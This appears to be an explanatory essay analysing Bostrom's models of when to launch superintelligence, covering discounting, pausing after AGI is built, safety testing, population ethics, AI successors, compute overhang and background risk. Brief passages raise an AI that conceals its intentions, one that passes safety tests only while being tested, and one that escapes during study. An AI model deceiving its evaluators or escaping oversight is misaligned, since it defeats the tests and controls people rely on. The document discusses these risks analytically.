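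Real decision-makers might still put off the launch forever. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". Whoever is in charge at any given time might also be healthy and middle-aged, with a personal interest in waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that the danger is real if one country or international body controls the date.

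### Impatience and the quality of later life

The basic model counts a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. Bostrom also discounts later years, as in the previous section, and lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer. If ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate and q0 and q1 are again the quality of life before and after the launch, his results amount to this threshold:

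p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r).

The table applies it with 10% safety progress and his original death rate. One row adds the risk aversion from the previous section (γ = 0.26). In that row, the acceptable risk depends slightly on the starting risk.

| Assumptions | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
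| 3% discount, same quality | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 25% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good | 32% | None | 4.1 years |

Discounting by itself favors waiting, because it reduces the value of the distant extra years far more than the value of the near ones lost to an early death. The effect is largest when safety improves slowly. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With a 95% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, the calculated wait is 784 years, which for people now alive means never.

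If people expect life to be better after the launch, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead, because impatient people want the improvement soon. For someone who expects life to be twice as good, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%. Slow progress can undo this effect. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, higher discount rates lengthen the wait even for someone who expects life to be twice as good.

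No improvement in quality, however large, justifies launching immediately at every level of risk. As q1 grows, the risk threshold for launching immediately approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is about 34% with a 3% discount rate and a 10% rate of progress. Someone who expected paradise and faced a 50% risk would still do best to wait about three and a half years, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching it.

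These additions also make the result less sensitive to the death rate. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, replacing the constant 2.5% death rate with the more realistic rising one lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 10 when the starting risk is 50%. In this version, much of the reason to hurry is to get a better life sooner, which people can want even if they are in no danger of dying soon.

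### Racing to AGI, then pausing

The analysis so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress will be uneven, because researchers do not yet have the systems they most need to understand. For now, they can study weaker models and develop general methods. Once AGI exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

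He therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls during the pause as follows. The last column starts from a 50% risk.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Risk removed, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
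| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

If AGI were available today, the best pause in this scenario would last 1.3 years, until the end of the fast stage, because the stopping rule allows a launch at a higher risk once progress slows. Bostrom's results imply that while research removes 25% of the risk a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 10%. When progress slows to 5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to a little over 30%. A risk of 26% is therefore too high during the fast stage but acceptable afterward. A system that started with a risk of 80% would still have a risk of 42% when the fast stage ended, and the best pause would last 6.3 years.

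All this assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch and moderate risk aversion. The best pause also depends on how the death rate changes during it. If other medical advances cut annual mortality to 1/1,400 without a launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If AI just short of AGI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to under 7 months. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in the death rate more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines take years to test and distribute.

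He then asks what would happen if people could also bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. In his model, the best course is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch once the risk has fallen to 26%. Waiting the five years and then pausing for 1.3 years would lower the risk to 20%, but at a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 12% of people would die during the extra five years.

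Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would hurry to build AGI and then take their time before releasing it, as a ship may cross the open sea at full speed but approach the dock carefully. The argument supports releasing each system as soon as it works only when the risk is already low.

Early speed followed by a pause is the better strategy only under several conditions, and in a close case the result again depends on the death rate. An extra year before AGI is worthwhile if the risk at the eventual launch would still exceed the stopping threshold for research at that earlier stage. Counting plain years of life, the threshold for 5% progress is 32% at a death rate of 2.5%, but only about 12% at 0.75%. The 26% risk in the example lies between the two, so the extra year is worthwhile only at the lower death rate. With the realistic rising death rate,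 the hurried course gives people about 1,025 more years on average and the unhurried one about 1,065. The unhurried course also comes out slightly ahead if one changes only the death rate and keeps Bostrom's assumptions about discounting, quality of life and risk aversion.

The case for hurrying toward AGI also depends partly on the windfall, the faster safety research that having the finished system would allow. The rates of 70% and 25% are illustrations, and researchers might learn much less from an AGI than he hopes, particularly if it is hard to understand or conceals what it would do once released.

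The case for hurrying depends on hurrying not making AGI itself more dangerous. In the model, an accelerated program loses only the safety research that would have happened in the skipped years. A real program might also choose a riskier design, skip checks or leave governments unprepared. Those effects would raise the risk at the start of the pause and could easily outweigh the six percentage points at stake in the example.

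The model also assumes that an AGI is harmless until someone launches it. But researchers would have to run the system to study it, and it might escape or be stolen. Every month of the pause would then carry risk, and arriving early with a dangerous system would be much less attractive.

Finally, a pause requires a developer that is able to stop. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is ahead by a few months at most. That lead might be enough for the very rapid stage, but a pause of 1.3 years would require competitors to stop as well, and a race to AGI may leave them unwilling to. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire and denies that his models imply any particular policy.

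### What safety tests add

The models above assume the risk is known, but in practice developers would have to decide without knowing whether a system was fairly safe or almost certain to kill everyone. Bostrom represents this uncertainty by supposing that the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another 20% of the risk, and the probability that a system fails the test equals its current risk.

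Suppose AGI exists today, and the average risk falls from 50% to 40% by the time of the first test. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24%, while failing raises it to about 64%. Several test results together can identify a terrible system, but they are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

When developers can test a system, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a launch date fixed in advance. Developers launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. In the scenario above, with AGI available at once, they wait an average of 1.4 years to launch a system whose true risk begins at 1%, because they don't yet know that it is safe, and 8.9 years to launch one whose risk begins at 99%.

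Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, and it can raise or lower the risk at launch. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In a similar scenario with faster progress during the third stage, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. People still do better overall because they spend less time waiting for systems that turn out to be safer. The gains from testing range from 0.06% to 3.6% of total value across the eight scenarios. Bostrom says they are small partly because he assumed weak and infrequent tests.

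The model leaves out the possibility that a system could recognize the tests and behave well only while they lasted, which would make them much less useful. It also assumes that developers act on the results. Bostrom calls their willingness to do so crucial, because a company that would launch even after a failed test gains nothing by testing.

### Who should prefer an earlier launch

People with fewer years left than average should accept more risk and an earlier launch, as in the now-or-never model, because their m0 in the stopping rule is higher. With 10% safety progress, no discounting and a constant hazard, someone who expects to live 10 more years should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second nearly 13 years.

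The difference is even greater for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Their chance of dying this year is already about 0.07%, the same rate the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Waiting another year barely lowers their chance of living to see the launch, so their own risk of death gives them almost no reason to hurry until they are older. If they have a high p(doom) and still want a launch soon, they must have another reason, such as hope for a better life or concern for older relatives.

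According to Bostrom, poor and unhappy people also have more reason to favor an early date, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In the version with a 3% discount, if the risk starts at 50%, someone who expects life to become ten times as good would wait 4.1 years, while someone who expects it to become twice as good would wait 6.7. The argument applies to poor people only if the benefits reach them about as soon as they reach everyone else.

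Poverty also tends to shorten life. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in years remaining is narrower because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom concludes that poor people probably still have fewer years left on average.

A policy that weighs everyone's interests equally would set the date somewhere between these groups' preferences. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because it gives more weight to people who are old, sick or poor. Those who are old or sick are also the least able to wait for better odds.

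Old people have fewer years ahead than the young but have already had more, so whether they count as worse off depends on how one measures a life. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favor the 10-year-old just for having lived less so far, since without the drug both would die at the same age.

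He prefers to compare total lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people ever will. Far more people are younger than 80 than are much older, so on the whole this measure gives the young less weight and favors an earlier launch. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because many children there die in infancy.

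But this ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. If a launch kills everyone, a five-year-old will have had a far shorter life than an 80-year-old. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives actually turn out would give great weight to the child's loss, and might want to wait longer than someone who weighs everyone equally. The case for hurrying on behalf of the worst off is therefore strongest for people who have not lived long and will die soon without treatment, such as a child with terminal cancer.

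## Whether only existing people count

The calculations in the last two sections count only people already alive, so the harm of extinction in them is about 8 billion deaths. Someone who also values the lives of people who might be born later will often reach the opposite conclusion, because a ten-year delay hardly shortens a future that could last millions of years.

This disagreement matters most when faster development raises the risk of extinction. If speed lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, someone who cares about all future generations can favor racing as readily as someone who cares only about people alive today.

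### Making people happy and making happy people

The modern debate grew out of utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as they can. The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) argued that this does not mean a couple ought to have a child simply because the child would be happy. He reasoned that nonexistent people are not a special kind of people, so if the couple has no child, no child misses out. In 1973 he gave his best-known summary of this view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

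Broome (2005) describes an "intuition of neutrality", the view that how good a person's life would be is not a reason for or against creating her. He thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject, and he shares it. Her effects on others still count, such as the joy she may bring her family or the demands she may place on other people's resources.

Derek Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, distinguishes two forms of utilitarian principle. Under the impersonal form, people should increase happiness, while under the person-affecting form they should do what affects people for the better. The best-known impersonal theory is the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, whoever enjoys it. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, takes the impersonal side and concludes that humanity has reason to settle planets across the galaxy and create trillions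 of happy lives. He thinks this reason is about as strong as the reason to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

Neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as it was. If parents could have a child with a well-being of 5 or the same child with a well-being of 100, each outcome would be exactly as good as not having the child. The two outcomes would then be equally good, but the one at 100 is plainly better. Hilary Greaves credits this argument to Broome in *Population axiology* and surveys the main attempts at a better theory.

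| Version | Whose well-being counts | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive when the decision is made | If nobody in either future is alive yet, a hellish future is no worse than a blissful one |
| Actualism | Everyone who does in fact live at some time | Which of two futures is better can depend on which one happens |
| Necessitarianism | Everyone who will exist whatever people choose | Adding a third option can change which of the other two is better |
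| Harm minimization | Everyone in an outcome, but only for how far they fall short of the best life open to them | It can be wrong to create a very happy person who could have been happier still |

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence come closest to presentism. Under necessitarianism, only the particular people who will exist whatever happens count. That excludes most members of future generations, even though somebody will be alive in 2100 on almost any course short of extinction. A change as large as the arrival of superintelligence would soon affect who meets whom and when they have children, so beyond the next year or so, few of the people born after an early launch would also be born after a late one.

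### The non-identity problem

The same fact about birth creates the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived even moments later, they would probably have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of Parfit's in which a community decides to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then becomes much worse. By then, everyone alive owes their existence to the decision, because conservation would have led to other people being born. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong.

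An early launch of superintelligence could have the same structure. Suppose it gave people now alive long and excellent lives, but left later generations with dull lives controlled by machines. Nobody in those generations could complain that a slower course would have been better for them, because then they would not have existed. A supporter of speed who counts only harm to particular people would have to accept that the dull future is no reason against launching early.

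Many people would rather say that a good future is better than a dull one, but that it makes no moral difference whether there are future people at all. Broome's argument applies here too, with whole generations in place of the child. Anyone who holds both views has to say that a world with future people and a world without them are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers accept this, but Greaves objects that the more widely one applies incomparability, the more comparisons with obvious answers it leaves undecided, such as one in which a single extra person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

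Some defenders of neutrality hold that it is bad to create people who will suffer, though not good to create people who will be happy. Pummer thinks no one has successfully defended this asymmetry, but it is popular, and it makes the combined view harder to hold. If the asymmetry is right, future happiness gives no reason for caution, but the risk of lasting misery does, so anyone who accepts both the asymmetry and the combined view must also believe that speed adds little to that risk.

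The total view, however, implies that for any world of very happy people there is a better one, with a vastly larger population, in which every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have since proved that no theory can satisfy every intuitively compelling condition on how to compare populations. The objections to person-affecting views are serious, but anyone who rejects these views must accept some other unwelcome result.

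### "Astronomical Waste" and the later paper

Bostrom himself made the most influential impersonal argument for putting safety ahead of speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It assumes 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people around each, or 10^23 people. Every second of delay in settling the region then loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

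Bostrom concludes that this does not justify developing technology as fast as possible, although he first presents it as if it did. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades, so it is not worth risking the whole future to start a little earlier. He calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

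The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the future would last T years, all equally valuable, and that a delay of d years raises the chance of reaching it from P to P + Δ. Waiting is better if (P + Δ)(T − d) > PT, or

d < TΔ/(P + Δ).

If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would be worth a delay of up to about 11 million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can simplify "maximize total well-being" to "minimize existential risk."

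He then considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to share in the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Preventing it would be very important, but on the same scale as fighting poverty and disease. Bostrom, however, thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below about 1%. If some people now alive might live to enjoy an enormously better future, they could lose it either through extinction or by dying of old age before technology can save them. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the two dangers, and would emphasize speed more than a total utilitarian would.

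Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance with numbers, so it does not contradict the earlier one. In a footnote, Bostrom describes *Astronomical Waste* as showing that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective. He planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper but dropped it to save space. In the opening note to the forum version, he says that he might never write it, and that a judgment about the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. He told a critic in the comments that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view.

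Some readers found this hard to reconcile with the paper's wording. The paper makes the restriction clear in its title and abstract, but in its conclusion it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without repeating that this holds only if existing people are all that matters. From the impersonal perspective the analogy is poor, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future generations from existing, as human extinction would.

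### The case for putting existing people first

Some supporters of acceleration doubt that anyone can act sensibly on behalf of the far future. Economists with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, and hardly anyone would accept a ruinous war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. These supporters argue that the deaths a delay would cause are fairly predictable but its effects in the distant future are not, so policy should be based mostly on the effects on people now alive.

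This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the far future, but we can easily predict that an extinct humanity would have no descendants. The main uncertainty is whether a delay would lower the chance of extinction, which matters just as much to people now alive. Even with this uncertainty, a total utilitarian could ignore the effect of delay only if the chance that it helps and the chance that it hurts cancelled out almost exactly.

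Other supporters object to how large the numbers are. If 10^23 possible people count equally with the 8 billion who exist, even a tiny change in the risk of catastrophe outweighs any benefit to existing people. Many people take this as proof that the theory contains a mistake. It is a strong reason to limit the weight of possible people, but it doesn't show that the weight should be zero.

People who give priority to the living can still favor some delay. One supporter of acceleration would gladly delay AI for a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay to lower it by one point, because close to a billion people would die in the meantime. The models in the previous section support both judgments. This supporter does not hold the combined view, because they think the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. But the moral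 argument does not depend on that forecast, so someone with a high p(doom) can use it too.

Nicholas Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is worried about extinction from AI but thinks people should worry less, because everyone now alive is already going to die and AGI is the only plausible way to prevent that. Extinction, he writes, is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." Given a choice between stopping AI entirely and developing AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it.

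Decker regards nonexistence as neither good nor bad, and he uses the non-identity problem to support his position. If one could ask the people who would be born in a world without AGI whether they accept the risk, they would refuse, because AGI would mean that they never existed. But almost any other change in history would also have prevented their births, so he thinks the question makes little sense. One would have to ask everyone who could ever have existed, and he considers the right answer in that case unknowable. He prefers to go by the wishes of the living and believes they would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

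The weakest part of this argument is the claim that extinction only rearranges deaths. The timing of a death matters a great deal to the person who dies. A five-year-old who dies this year instead of at 80 loses nearly her whole life, and if timing didn't matter, a cure for aging would have little value either. One of Decker's readers made the related point that if the preferences of the living set the standard, near-term losses should count heavily, because most people care more about the coming years than about the distant future. By that standard, making 8 billion deaths happen sooner is an enormous loss. Decker's comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, as the now-or-never model does.

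A critic of Bostrom's paper raised a different objection, asking what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. If one of them had accepted a 97% risk of extinction, as the now-or-never model allows, humanity would very probably have ended then. Presentism implies that this generation would have done nothing wrong by leaving no descendants. People who are glad their ancestors did not take such gambles have some reason to think that future people matter.

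### How little weight on the future is enough

Most people give possible future people some weight, but less than they give people alive today. To calculate how much weight someone can give future people and still prefer speed, let w be the value of a year of life for someone not yet born, relative to a year for someone alive today. At w = 0 only existing people count, and at w = 1 everyone counts equally.

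In this illustration, launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting ten years lowers the risk to 9%. There are 8.2 billion people alive, and those who live to see a successful launch can expect 1,400 more years. Without a launch, people's death rate starts at 0.75% a year and rises as they age, as in the more realistic case in the previous section. Launching now gives each person alive today an expected 1,260 more years. Waiting gives them about 1,172, because nearly 9% of them die during the decade. The delay therefore reduces the life expectancy of people now alive by about 88 years each, or 720 billion years in total.

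If humanity survives, people not yet born will live F years in all. Waiting raises the chance of this future by one percentage point, so speed is better if

w < 720 billion/(0.01 × F).

The third column of the table applies this rule. The last column repeats the calculation for a delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 5%.

| Size of the future | Years of life (F) | Speed wins if w is below (risk falls to 9%) | Speed wins if w is below (risk falls to 5%) |
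|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people for 1,000 years | 10^13 | Any weight up to 1 | 60% |
| 10 billion people for 1 million years | 10^16 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 10 billion people for 1 billion years | 10^19 | 0.0007% | 0.00006% |
| 10^23 people for 1 billion years | 10^32 | 1 in 1.4 billion billion | 1 in 17 billion billion |

If the future is as large as *Astronomical Waste* describes, waiting is better than racing unless future people count for almost nothing. Even if humanity never leaves Earth but lasts a million years, giving an unborn person 1% of the weight of a living one is enough to favor waiting. This calculation ignores any loss to future people from the delay itself, but in the largest future that loss is only about a millionth of the gain from lower risk.

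The first row shows that someone who expects humanity to last only another thousand years, perhaps because of war or engineered diseases, can value future people equally and still favor speed over waiting ten years for a one-point reduction in risk. For that reduction, the total view favors waiting only if humanity lasts about 7,000 years or more. If ten years of safety work would instead bring the risk down to about 2% or less, people now alive would benefit from the delay, so waiting would be better even at w = 0.

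A person might also be unsure whether future people count. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine the idea that one should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. One of their cases is an action that makes the present generation slightly better off but adds to the risk of extinction. They show that if the future population is large enough, this approach favors the same option as the total view, even when a person thinks that view is very unlikely. The table gives an example. If a person is torn between the total view and presentism, and both views give a year of a living person's life the same value, w is the probability that the total view is correct.

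The result depends on using the same unit for both theories. Greaves and Ord also discuss a method that gives each theory an equal range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. In the example, 0 is immediate extinction and 1 is certain success today. The size of the future then no longer matters, because its full value is always 1. For existing people, launching now scores 0.90 and waiting about 0.84. For the future, launching now scores 0.90 and waiting 0.91. Launching now scores higher overall if a person gives the future less than about 86% of the total weight, or less than about 34% when waiting lowers the risk to 5%.

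A supporter of speed therefore has to be clear about what "some weight for future generations" means. Giving the future half the weight on this scale can still favor speed, but giving each future person even a millionth of a living person's weight rules speed out if the future is as large as the one in *Astronomical Waste*. The common unit seems more natural for someone who is unsure which theory is true, since a year of a living person's life has the same value under both. Setting aside a limited share for the future is easier to defend if one thinks the living have special claims, as parents think their own children do. Under the equal-range method, however, the answer can change with the outcomes one chooses as best and worst.

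Another option is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. A person who is 60% confident that only existing people count could then ignore future people. Greaves and Ord reject this approach, partly because it gives the person no reason to find out what the other theories recommend, even if they are only slightly less likely. If there are many theories and the most likely one has only a 10% chance of being right, a person following it can also end up choosing an option they are 90% sure is much worse. But Greaves and Ord have some sympathy for readers who would rather give up expected moral value than let a theory they find improbable decide everything.

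### What living people want for the future

Future generations can matter even on a person-affecting view if living people want there to be some. A grandmother may want her family to continue, and a scientist may hope that others will finish her work. One critic of Bostrom's paper suggested imagining that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, but on the simplest person-affecting view nothing has gone wrong, unless the lack of new generations makes later life worse for the people who remain.

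Opinions differ on how strongly people want humanity to survive. Governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years, which suggests concern for people who will live long after today's voters. But governments spend far more on today's voters, and people in most countries are having fewer children. All of this is weak evidence of how people feel about extinction, since someone who wants no children may still hope that humanity survives.

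In the example above, we can measure the strength of this wish by how many extra years of life each living person would value as much as humanity's survival after their own death. If a decade's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the wish would have to be worth nearly 9,000 years for waiting to be better, which is more than six times a 1,400-year life. If the delay lowers the risk by five points, about 730 years would be enough, or roughly half of such a life.

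Counted this way, the wish for a continuing world can change the answer when safety research makes good progress. But it never outweighs everything else, as the number of future lives does on the total view, because there is a limit to what 8 billion people would give up for their descendants. Concern for children already alive does not add to the figure, since the model counts their lives directly.

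### Whether AI successors could replace humanity

Some people think that human extinction would be less than a total loss if AI systems survived. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a nearly lifeless planet, but an AI that killed everyone could go on to build its own civilization and spread through space. They accept that killing 8 billion people would be a terrible disaster, but they think the huge future described in *Astronomical Waste* would still take place with different inhabitants. They see no good reason to think that only biological beings can be conscious, or that human values deserve priority over those of AI.

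Combining this view with a person-affecting one requires care, because AI minds that do not exist yet are future people for the purposes of this argument. Someone who is neutral about creating happy humans should be just as neutral about creating happy machines, and so cannot count the machines' happiness as compensation for human deaths. The argument works better as a reply to people who already hold an impersonal view. If it is right, they have overestimated how bad extinction by AI would be on their own theory.

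Even then, the AI future has to be almost exactly as good as the human one, because a small shortfall in a very large future outweighs everything that could happen to the people now alive. If the AI future were 99% as good, extinction by AI would destroy 1% of the long-term value instead of all of it, and the limits on w in the table would be 100 times higher. For the largest future, the limit would still be only about 1 in 14 million billion.

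The AI future might fall short in several ways. Its inhabitants might not be conscious, which Bostrom has called a "Disneyland without children". They might be conscious but unhappy, or put nearly all their resources into goals that benefit no one. *Astronomical Waste* counts as an existential risk any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a thriving but almost worthless machine civilization would still be a catastrophe. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are. Doubts that consciousness requires biology weaken only the worry that the inhabitants would not be conscious.

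Defenders of AI successors also ask what a delay would achieve if machines will eventually run the world anyway. They think critics have to show that waiting would permanently improve the far future, and they doubt that anyone can. Critics could answer that the first superintelligent systems may have goals that last for a very long time. A few years of alignment research could then influence everything that follows, although it is hard to say how likely this is.

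AI minds might also be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls such beings "super-beneficiaries" and notes that they could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view, while common moral norms would demand much more of everyone else. On the total view, a future full of them could be better than any human future, even if humans had to die to make room. A total utilitarian who expects this outcome has no impersonal reason to fear extinction by AI as such, and can consistently have a very high p(doom) and still want to hurry. Most people would find that conclusion monstrous, and many would take it as evidence against the total view and as another reason to insist that existing people have claims of their own.

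## Arguments that faster development lowers the risk

Someone can favor faster development because she thinks it lowers the risk of extinction. If she puts that risk at 70% with slow development and 60% with fast development, the fast course is better on almost any moral view, including the total view. She doesn't have to prioritize people alive today or care unusually much about a longer life. She may also be more pessimistic than most people who want a pause.

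An argument that a pause would raise the risk supports, at most, continuing at the present pace. Justifying faster development takes a further argument, and several of the best-known arguments for speed lack one.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

AI systems generally become more capable when developers train them with more computing power, or compute. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the ban, so developers could train systems with far more compute as soon as it ended. If the available compute doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. Better algorithms could accumulate in the same way. Capabilities might jump when the ban ended, and safety researchers would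 have little time to study each new generation of systems.

For an overhang to raise the risk, the pause has to let chips or algorithms keep improving and then end abruptly. A given advance must also be more dangerous when it happens quickly, which isn't obvious. In Gan's model, a pause has two opposite effects even if researchers learn nothing from it. The developer runs its current system for longer, which adds risk. But it then has extra compute and moves through the later, more capable stages faster, so it spends fewer months exposed to the risk of each. The effects cancel out for a pause that begins 12.8 months into the scenario. An earlier pause lowers the total risk, and a later one raises it.

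This result assumes that the monthly risk from development is proportional to its speed. At twice the speed, the monthly risk doubles but the developer needs only half as many months, so the total stays the same. If the monthly risk quadrupled instead, the total would double, and catching up after a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress. That seems quite possible, because people need time to notice problems and fix them, but nobody has measured it. Gan also reports that the AI Futures Project worries that if an international agreement kept developers from using much of their compute, AI might advance extremely quickly after the agreement lapsed.

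The worry about overhangs has little historical support. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear case. Land speed records came closest, but their catch-up growth did not last. One reader replied that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during one. This is a fair reason not to rely on the historical cases, but it leaves the overhang argument without any precedent.

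Even if the argument is right, it mostly concerns how to pause. An agreement could limit chip production as well as training, or relax its limits gradually. The argument also gives no reason to produce chips faster, since a larger stock would mean a bigger jump after any later pause.

### Other dangers that AI could reduce

An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might destroy humanity while it waits for safer AI. If aligned superintelligence could prevent such disasters, every year of delay adds a year of exposure to them.

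This argument depends on the difference between two kinds of risk. Background risk, also called state risk, is a chance of catastrophe that recurs every year while the world remains vulnerable. Transition risk is a one-off danger, such as the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone when its developers launch it. Facing background risk is like crossing a street under sniper fire, where it makes sense to run because every second in the open adds danger. Facing transition risk is like crossing a minefield, where running doesn't help and leaves less time to check each step.

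Binder's 2021 model weighs the two against each other, assuming that humanity wants only to maximize its chance of reaching a safe future. Let b be the yearly background risk of extinction and p the risk of launching today. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by a larger proportion each year than b. If safety research reduces the launch risk at a constant rate r, humanity should launch once p has fallen to

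b/(b + r).

Binder's rule is almost the same as Bostrom's stopping rule, but with human extinction in place of individual deaths. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10%, Binder's rule is to wait until the launch risk is about 1%. Bostrom's basic model allows a launch at 18.6%, because 2.5% of the people included in it die every year.

A government that feared for its own survival would also accept more risk. If it saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, then under the rule it would launch at a risk of about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by making a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

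### Example: a background risk of 0.2% a year

As an illustration, suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.2% chance of wiping out humanity each year, or about 18% over a century, and successfully launching advanced AI would remove these dangers. Suppose also that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and each year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point.

Launching now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting a year gives it 0.998 × 0.81, or about 80.8%, so waiting is better. If Δ is the amount by which a year of research lowers the launch risk, speed wins only if

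b > Δ/(1 − p + Δ).

In this case b would have to exceed 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2% a year, six times the assumed background risk. At that rate, humanity would have about a 70% chance of dying out within a century from causes other than AI.

| Risk of launching now | Yearly background risk above which speed wins, if research removes one point a year | Yearly safety gain below which speed wins, if background risk is 0.2% |
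|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.18 points |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.16 points |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.10 points |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.02 points |

The higher the launch risk, the more background danger it takes to justify hurrying. If the launch risk is 90% and a year's delay lowers it by one point, the chance of surviving the launch rises by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. Hurrying would then make sense only if other dangers carried an extinction risk of about 9% a year, and very few people think the risk is anywhere near that high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else combined. But the rate of safety progress also matters, so a pessimist who thinks further research won't make AI safer should hurry even if the background risk is tiny.

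If the one-point gains continued, waiting the full 20 years would be best, giving humanity about a 96% chance of survival instead of 80%. Progress would probably slow, but if researchers instead removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would still be about 22 years.

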